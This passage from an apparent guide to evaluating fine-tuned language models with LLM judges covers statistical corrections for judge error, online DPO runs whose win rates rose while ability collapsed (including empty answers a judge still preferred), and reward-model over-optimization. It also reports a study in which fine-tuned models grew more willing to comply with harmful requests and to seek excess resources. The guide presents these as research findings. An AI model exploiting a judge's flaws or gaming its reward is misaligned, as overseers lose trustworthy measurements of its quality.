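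The proof doesn't apply to the example team's win rate, because 76% agreement between the judge and people is well above the 58% win rate. The general limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still applies. For a win rate near 50%, with errors equally common in both directions, that limit is above two only if the judge and people agree on more than 85% of pairs, which is more often than the human labelers on MT-Bench agreed with each other.

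## When correction reverses a comparison: two models on MMLU-Pro

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on answers from the model under evaluation. An older correction uses the labels only to measure how often the judge errs, so an evaluator might label one model's answers and reuse the error rates for later models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two models, and the correction made the model that was actually 5 percentage points better appear 33 points worse.

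### Working back from the judge's errors

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge marks each answer as good or bad. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly good answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of truly bad answers it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is good, the judge accepts a share

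$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The second term is the bad answers that the judge accepts by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of the answers, the true share of good answers is $(0.6+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1)$, or 50%. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones. If 75% of the answers were good, its acceptance rate would on average match the true share, because it would reject as many good answers as it accepted bad ones. If 90% were good, it would accept only 84%.

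For a win rate, a new answer counts as good if people prefer it to the baseline's. A tie counts as half a point. On the example team's 60 labeled pairs, the judge gave the new model 79% of the points where the human preferred the new model's answer and 36% where the human preferred the baseline's. The corrected win rate is $(0.58-0.36)/(0.79-0.36)$, or 51%, about the same as the 51.5% from prediction-powered inference. But the standard error is about 11 points, nearly double the earlier 5.9.

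### Confidence intervals and label budgets

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to language-model judges and gave it a confidence interval. With $n$ judged answers and a separate calibration set of $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad answers, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

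The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of judged answers, and the other two come from the limited number of labels. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate. They tested the intervals on win rates for six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 points wide.

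For the judge in the example above, 300 judged answers and 60 labels (half of them on good answers) give a standard error of 9.6 points. The 60 labels alone would give 6.5 points. Even with unlimited judged answers, matching that precision with this judge would take about 100 labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. This threshold applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction, whereas the weighted form of prediction-powered inference can give a poor judge little weight.

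They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels. After a pilot with about 10 good and 10 bad answers, the team should aim for

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

For the example judge, this means 32 bad and 28 good answers out of 60 when it accepts 60% of all answers, and 43 bad and 17 good when it accepts 40%. However, a team can't know whether an answer is good until someone has labeled it, and choosing answers by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates. The rule is therefore most useful to a team that already has labeled answers, usually from other models.

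Reusing such a stock is valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models' answers. Suppose 40% of an old model's answers are good and 60% of a new model's are. The example judge would accept 54% and 66%, overrating the old model by 14 points and the new one by 6. Subtracting the old 14 points from the new 66% would give 52%, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 60% because it allows the share of good answers to change. Lee and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage over prediction-powered inference.

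### Gemma and Qwen

Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler knew both models' true accuracy. For the calibration set, Fiedler used a random third of the questions, about 430 in mathematics and 240 in biology, and took the labels from the answer key instead of from humans.

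The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is called Youden's J:

$$J=q_0+q_1-1$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. These are its values for each judge and model, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 [0.30, 0.49] | 0.52 [0.42, 0.61] | −0.12 [−0.25, 0.02] |
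| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 [0.55, 0.73] | 0.67 [0.58, 0.76] | −0.03 [−0.14, 0.08] |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 [−0.06, 0.25] | 0.38 [0.28, 0.49] | −0.29 [−0.46, −0.13] |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 [0.03, 0.34] | 0.53 [0.42, 0.64] | −0.35 [−0.51, −0.19] |

Mistral Large was a fairly useful judge of Qwen's biology answers but almost useless for Gemma's. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been justified, since a model can reach the right choice by poor reasoning, but they count as errors when measuring accuracy.

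Fiedler then estimated Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in several ways. The shared correction used labels from Qwen alone and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as a team might do when comparing a new model with one it already has labels for. The separate correction used each model's own labels, and therefore twice as many. The table gives the results in percentage points. The PPI++ estimates in it use the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models.

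| Subject and judge | True | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 [−7.8, −1.6] | −8.9 [−15.6, −3.0] | −3.7 [−17.6, 8.1] | −0.9 [−8.4, 5.9] |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 [−7.0, −0.7] | −5.7 [−10.6, −1.0] | −0.8 [−8.6, 7.2] | −0.8 [−8.3, 6.0] |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 [−17.3, −7.9] | −33.0 [−49.3, −19.4] | −0.2 [−63.5, 52.8] | +14.9 [5.9, 23.7] |
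| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 [−16.5, −6.3] | −21.8 [−34.1, −11.7] | −6.6 [−64.1, 34.6] | +13.7 [4.2, 22.4] |

The uncorrected scores already ranked the better model lower in biology, and the shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the same correction produced a significant lead for Qwen with both judges.

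### Why the error grows as J falls

The judge's acceptance rate can be written as $p=J\theta+(1-q_0)$. If two models have the same error rates, a true difference between them therefore shrinks by a factor of J in the judge's scores, and the correction divides by J to restore it:

$$\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B=\frac{p_A-p_B}{J}$$

For biology under Mistral Large, this gives $-12.7/0.38$, or −33 points. Dividing by J also enlarges any error in the scores, by a factor of 2.6 when J is 0.38 and 11 when it is 0.09. As long as J is positive, the shared correction can widen the judge's reported gap but can't change which model is ahead, so it can't fix the result when the judge ranks the wrong model higher.

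When the error rates differ, using model B's rates for model A adds a bias to A's estimate of

$$\frac{\theta_A(q_{1,A}-q_{1,B})-(1-\theta_A)(q_{0,A}-q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

In biology, the shared estimate put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, while its true accuracy was 76.6%. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.24 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and its specificity was 0.05 lower. These differences bias the estimate by about −46 points, which accounts for most of the error.

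Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A difference clearly away from zero, as in biology, is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models. But an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them, as the mathematics results show. The difference in J can be zero while the bias is large, because opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel in J but add up in the bias. A report should therefore give each model's sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

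PPI++ was the most accurate method overall, but it overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 10 points. With twice as many labels, its estimates of the lead were +14.2 and +13.3, with intervals that excluded the true +4.8. Fiedler links this to the poor judges. An unlucky choice of calibration questions is at least as plausible, because every estimate used the same split. Mistral Large's scores for Gemma have a J of 0.09, so the best weight on them is below 0.1, and Gemma's estimate of 81% must be close to its plain accuracy on the calibration questions. Those questions were probably easier for Gemma than the rest.

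### Why fine-tuning makes reuse risky

A fine-tuned model differs from its original in the style of its answers, among other things, and a judge's errors can depend on style. Suppose the example judge scores the original model's answers one at a time, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Training then makes the answers more polished without making more of them good, and the judge becomes more lenient, accepting 95% of the good answers and 35% of the bad ones. J is still 0.6. If half the answers are good, the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 65%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 58%. The team would report a gain of 8 points for a model that hadn't improved, and a model that was 5 points worse would appear 3 points better.

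Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same bias formula for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer tasks also tend to be harder. Still, a judge's error rates may change if training makes a model's answers longer.

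In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's success rate with the same set of judge error rates. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the corrected scores never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people instead labeled a random sample of each agent's records, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. These results depend on how much the simulated judge's errors varied, so the correction could work better or worse for real agents.

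One could also model what changes the judge's errors. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the answers by a feature such as length, correcting each group separately, and averaging the results. This requires many labels if several features matter. Ameur and colleagues used 48 groups defined by length, type of task, and use of tools. The average error was 18.8 points with 600 labels and still 7.7 with 4,800. Labeling a random 12% of the target agent's own records reduced it to about 2 points, though they don't report how many labels that was.

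### Labels from both models

The remedy is to label answers from both models and correct each model's score with its own labels. Keeping the same number of labels per model doubles the labeling time from three hours to six. Alternatively, the team can split the original number of labels between the models. In Fiedler's mathematics test with Mistral Large, splitting the labels and using PPI++ gave an interval 14 points wide that contained the true value, while the shared correction gave one 13 points wide that did not.

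The example team is in a better position because it compares the answers in pairs. Each of its 60 labels already covers an answer from both models, so it doesn't need twice as many. But those labels are valid only for this version of the model. If the team trains another version and judges it against the same baseline, it needs to label a new random sample of pairs, which takes another three hours.

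Checking first whether the old error rates still apply would save little labeling. With 30 good and 30 bad answers labeled for each model, the margin of error for the difference in J would be about 0.28 for the example judge. The check would barely detect a change as large as the one in biology, and by then the team would have the labels it needs to correct each model separately.

The team should also fix the number of labels in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every new record. All the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of the simulations. Their alternative, a confidence sequence, is designed for repeated checking. Its intervals all contained the true value in 99.5% of the simulations, but they were wider.

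### How the correction methods compare

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models on 414 to 494 prompts, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. The methods saw only the judge's verdicts on the other prompts, and all the human votes together provided the true win rate. J was low, between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

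| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals excluded almost none of the possible win rates between 0% and 100%. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, they were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is so imprecise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The labels are also direct evidence of how often people prefer the new model, and PPI++ uses that evidence. Ignoring it lets the Rogan–Gladen formula work when the share of good answers changes, but this doesn't help a team that has a random sample of its own model's answers.

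Even the best methods gained nothing from these judges, since the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals no wider (23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula). Uncorrected scores were worse, because in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true win rate.

### Using only bounds on the errors

A team may know its judge's error rates only roughly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that bounds on sensitivity and specificity give bounds on the true rate. Suppose the team is confident only that sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. If the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the true rate is between 42% and 58%, before allowing for chance. When nobody has labeled the new model's answers, this range reflects the team's uncertainty better than a single corrected figure, but it is too wide to show a modest improvement.

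*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on the judge's error rates to get a single estimate. The method finds the true rate and error rates that make the human labels and judge verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. These bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. If the judge accepts 27 of 30 good answers, for example, its sensitivity has to lie between about 0.81 and 0.94. The bounds stop a few unusual labels from producing extreme estimates, but they introduce some bias when the true error rate is outside them.

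The reported gains are modest. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike, roughly what a team with 60 labels would gain from six more. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both versions set their limits using labels on the model being evaluated. If the limits came from an older model, both versions could be wrong in the same way as the shared correction.

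### Carrying a judge to another kind of task

The same question arises when a team keeps its judge but changes the task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. These probabilities are often overconfident, but developers can recalibrate them so that about 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted these adjustments on one of eight domains, such as mathematics, coding or summarization, and applied them to another. They tested 1,176 transfers, using 13 judges and answers from two models.

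In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling, which both stretches and shifts the judge's log-odds, made the probabilities less accurate 34% of the time when fitted on another domain. Temperature scaling, which only stretches or shrinks them, did so 9% of the time when fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. The gap between those figures exaggerates the benefit of new labels because the methods differ. Within each method, using 16 new labels instead of another domain's labels cut the rate from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling and from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so all these rates are rough.

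The difference in the evaluated model's accuracy between the two tasks was a poor guide to whether a team could skip the new labels. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that uses this difference to prove that an adjustment has failed. With 1,024 labels from the new domain, it detected only 13% of the failures. Using 16 labels to recalibrate the judge for the new task was more helpful.

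## Win rates that rise while ability falls: online DPO on small models

A corrected win rate estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers on the team's held-out prompts, so it can't reveal the loss of an ability that those prompts don't test. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) describes training four small models against judges of very different strength and measuring both win rate and general ability. In some cases, the judge preferred the trained model almost every time even though the model had become worse at answering ordinary test questions.

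### How online DPO works

In the DPO described so far, the preference pairs exist before training starts and never change. Online DPO makes new pairs during training from the policy's own answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed using a language model to label them. Oh and colleagues repeated this cycle over 625 training steps:

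1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The program selects pairs of these answers.
3. The training judge picks the better answer in each pair.
4. The program updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. The reference is still the model after supervised fine-tuning.

The policy therefore gets feedback on answers it would actually give. When Guo and colleagues had people compare summaries, the raters preferred the online model's in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest. But the policy can also learn to exploit new flaws in the judge. If it produces an odd answer that the judge overrates, the update makes such answers more probable, so more of them appear in the next batch and are rewarded again.

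### Two measurements of the same models

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each. The judges were:

- DeBERTa, a small reward model that they chose because it was weak
- Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety
- Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters
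- three sizes of GPT-5

The first measure was each trained model's win rate over its supervised starting point, according to the judge that had also labeled the training pairs. The second was the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks with answer keys, including ARC (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

Oh and colleagues report that models trained against DeBERTa on the harmlessness data often had win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points of accuracy. These are the averages and standard deviations over three seeds, with randomly chosen pairs:

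| Judge | Model | Win rate (%) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | −11.54 ± 16.03 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | −5.33 ± 1.50 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | −12.35 ± 14.08 |
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 ± 12.4 | −1.25 ± 1.61 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 ± 4.9 | 0.02 ± 0.85 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | −9.55 ± 15.90 |

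With Skywork or GPT-5-mini as the judge, the same three models had win rates of 61% to 86%, and their average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Averages that hide collapsed runs

Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points on average under Beaver, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Most likely, one of the three runs lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. Guessing would score roughly 36% on benchmarks like these, so a 28-point loss could leave a small model scoring little better than that.

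The same arithmetic weakens the headline result. Llama's win rate under DeBERTa averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7. Since a win rate can't exceed 100%, one run must have won only about 29% of comparisons and the others more than 90%. The run with the low win rate was probably the one that collapsed, and if so, the damage did show in its win rate. Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest case of ability falling despite a high win rate. It won 98% of comparisons but lost an average of 5.33 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.1), with little variation between seeds.

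Across the experiments with the three reward models, 9 of the 42 combinations of data, judge, model and selection method have a standard deviation this large. If each contains one collapsed run, about 7% of the 126 runs collapsed. At that rate, a team that trains with three seeds has an 80% chance of seeing no collapse. The earlier intervals for the noise floor assume a bell curve, so they don't cover such rare failures. A team should report every run separately and test the exact model it plans to release.

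Reading a few answers would have exposed the worst failures. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 by step 200, when 10 of 16 sampled answers were empty. By step 500 all 16 were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, which may be why a safety reward model gave it the higher score. A Llama model trained against DeBERTa replied to a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

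### Stronger judges and random pairs

A stronger judge didn't always prevent the damage. On UltraFeedback, all three small models lost 9 to 10 points of accuracy on average when trained against Skywork on random pairs, and the standard deviations again suggest that one run of each model collapsed. Gemma-2B's win rate was 53.0% with a standard deviation of 3.1, so every run was between about 49% and 57%. One of those runs had probably lost about 29 points of accuracy, yet Skywork still rated its answers about as good as the starting model's.

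Models trained on the helpfulness data with DeBERTa as the judge, however, won 89% to 96% of comparisons and gained a little accuracy. The risk therefore depends on the combination of judge and task, and a team can't rule it out by using a better judge. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on UltraFeedback with the GPT-5 judges, had win rates of 53% to 58%, and its accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 points. But those runs used a larger model and a learning rate five times lower, so the judges may not be the reason accuracy stayed stable.

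Oh and colleagues set out to test whether selecting pairs carefully makes online DPO more efficient. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Each cycle took 20 times as long as with random pairs, with no consistent gain. With the GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, active selection gave lower win rates, 49% to 52%.

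The paper suggests that active selection may still prevent collapses in fragile models, because it avoided them on the harmlessness data. On UltraFeedback, however, three of active selection's six combinations with reward models show the same signs of collapse, as many as with random pairs. The paper tests only one active method, but a small team has little reason to start with anything more complicated than random pairs.

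### The imitation models of 2023

People can also prefer a model that has become less capable. In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained such models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and had about 70 crowdworkers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

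Tests with answer keys gave a different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 generated examples similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

The models trained on broad data had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the raw LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. The imitation models' answers sounded confident and were well organized, and crowdworkers without expert knowledge missed the errors. GPT-4 showed the same preferences as the crowdworkers. Correcting a judge with the crowdworkers' labels wouldn't have helped, because the labels had the same fault.

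Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little or nothing to a model's knowledge or capabilities. Later work has shown that this was too general. By 2025, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes, developers had transferred complex problem-solving skills to smaller models by training them on a strong model's long step-by-step solutions, often with small datasets. Two findings limit this:

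- *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) finds that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from such solutions.
- *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) finds that copying a teacher's reasoning patterns makes a model answer correctly more often, but that the model can solve new kinds of problems only if the data also contain new knowledge.

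Fine-tuning can therefore add real ability, but high ratings still don't show that it has.

### Choosing tests that could reveal damage

The example team needs a small, fixed set of tests, which it gives to both the original and the fine-tuned model under the same settings. The choice of tests matters a great deal, as Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found with a 4-billion-parameter model. Yuan trained it with LoRA and a form of DPO that adjusts for answer length and includes an extra term to keep the preferred answers probable. Most of the preference pairs rewarded long, detailed answers about company filings. Yuan then gave the model three tests of 160 items each and averaged the results over eight seeds:

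| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call in JSON format | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

A team that tested only fact extraction would have found no damage. In the sorting task, the model had to reply with one of five fixed labels, and after training it often chose the wrong one or invented a new one, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Yuan suspects sorting got worse because a bare label is so unlike the long answers the training rewarded, though three tasks are too few to confirm this. The preference data contained no examples of sorting or fact extraction, so a task's absence from the data doesn't by itself predict damage.

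The team should therefore include some tasks whose answers look quite different from the ones it rewards in training. If it trains for clear, friendly explanations, it could test arithmetic, short factual answers and code. Code is a sensible choice even for a specialized model. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applied preference training to already fine-tuned code models, and their ability to write working programs got worse in 47.4% of cases and better in 15.8%.

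A test can reveal damage only if the original model does well on it. A model that scores 27% on four-option questions is barely above guessing, so damage would hardly lower its score. An easy test on which the model scores 90% is good for detecting a loss, though it is little use for measuring progress.

At least some of the tests should require the model to write its answers. The benchmarks Oh and colleagues used compare the probabilities a model gives to listed options, so a model could score well on them even if it had stopped writing anything. But written answers need a careful scoring program. Partway through Yuan's training, a strict program put accuracy on fact extraction at 61.6% when the true figure was 98.8%, because it rejected answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". Someone should read a few of the answers marked wrong before reporting a collapse.

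### Rules that a program can verify

Some instructions are easy to check automatically, such as "use at most 100 words" or "mention the word 'budget' three times". IFEval, which *LIFT* (2026) describes as the first benchmark of this kind, has 541 prompts, each with one to three such rules. A short Python function checks each rule, so the only cost is generating the answers.

Developers can train for these rules too. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. They wrote IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of rule, and leading models of the time scored below 50% on it. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 using the checking functions as rewards. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval score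 fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

In this case, the program's score rose while the judge's fell. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Models trained this way tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe's quality. A program can check whether an answer follows the rule, but not whether the recipe is usable. The example team should test its model on rules that weren't used in training and consider the results alongside the win rate.

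A small-budget check should also count empty answers, answers that hit the length limit and answers in the wrong language. Someone should also read 50 answers chosen at random. Even if all 50 are sensible, up to about 7% of the model's answers could still be broken, so reading can't replace the automatic counts.

### How large a drop a small test can detect

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong say anything about which is better. If these make up a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

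$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives. A fine-tuned model usually agrees with its original on most questions, so $d$ is often small, and the test is then more sensitive.

| Questions | Detectable change if 10% of results differ | If 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
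| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Suppose the team uses 200 mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model fails 28 that the original solved and solves 12 that the original failed, so $d$ is 20% and accuracy has dropped by 8 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.2/200}$, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the team has found real damage but doesn't know how serious it is.

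Averaging several answers per question helps here, as it does for win rates. In the worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which requires choosing the largest acceptable change in advance, in this case 5 points. An ability counts as preserved only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. Fact extraction passed the test, but tool calling did not. Its average loss was only 3.52 points, but the interval that accounted for the choice of questions reached −5.31.

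This standard is hard to meet with a small test. With 200 questions, if the two models' results differ on 10% of them, the 90% interval extends 3.7 points either side of the measured change. The team could then rule out a loss of 5 points only if the fine-tuned model got at most two fewer questions right than the original. With 500 questions, it could get up to 13 fewer.

### Why passing doesn't show better alignment

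Tests with answer keys measure a model's abilities, but alignment also concerns how the model uses them. A model could become more likely to help someone make a poison and still get the same score on a chemistry exam, because its ability in chemistry hasn't changed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* shows that even tests of behavior can miss such a change. The study fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests and to seek more resources than their task needed, but a score averaged over all the behavioral questions would not have shown this.

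One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful data grew. A team that fine-tunes a reasoning model should therefore test its behavior in both modes.

Safety tests, conversely, can miss a loss of helpfulness. The Gemma-2B model that returned only empty answers would get a perfect score on a test that counts only compliance with harmful requests, because it would never comply. If the example team wants to claim that its model is both safer and more helpful, it has to test the same model on harmful requests that the model should refuse and ordinary ones that it should answer.

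## Overfitting to one evaluator: models trained against a judge

The models in the previous section lost abilities that their judge didn't test. Training against a judge can also make answers worse at what the judge is supposed to measure, even as the judge's scores keep rising. To find out when this happens, researchers need a reliable measure of quality at many points in training. Human labels for all of them would cost too much, so researchers have mostly used a second model instead.

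### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold standard. Because the gold standard defined what a good answer was, they knew the true score at every point in the optimization.

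They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates make high-scoring answers more probable. For both methods, they measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

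$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the initial model is the DPO reference, this is the average of $s(x,y)$ over answers sampled from the policy. With LoRA, you can estimate it by generating answers and computing their log-probabilities with the adapter on and off. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold-standard score $R$ followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

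$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

- $R$ is 0 for the initial policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold-standard scores.
- $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true score improves as the policy starts to move.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly those gains shrink and then reverse. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.

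The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, best-of-n gives these true scores:

| Answers per prompt | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

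The small model's own score keeps rising down such a table, because the best of 60,000 answers always scores at least as well as the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

Random errors in the judge explain why the true score rises more slowly than the judge's. Suppose the judge's score is the true score plus independent noise. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both vary normally, the share of the judge's gain that is real is

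$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true score and the judge's error have equal variances, half the gain in the judge's score is real. That share stays the same as optimization continues, so this kind of noise can never make the true score fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. That rule works at ordinary lengths, but optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths where the rule fails.

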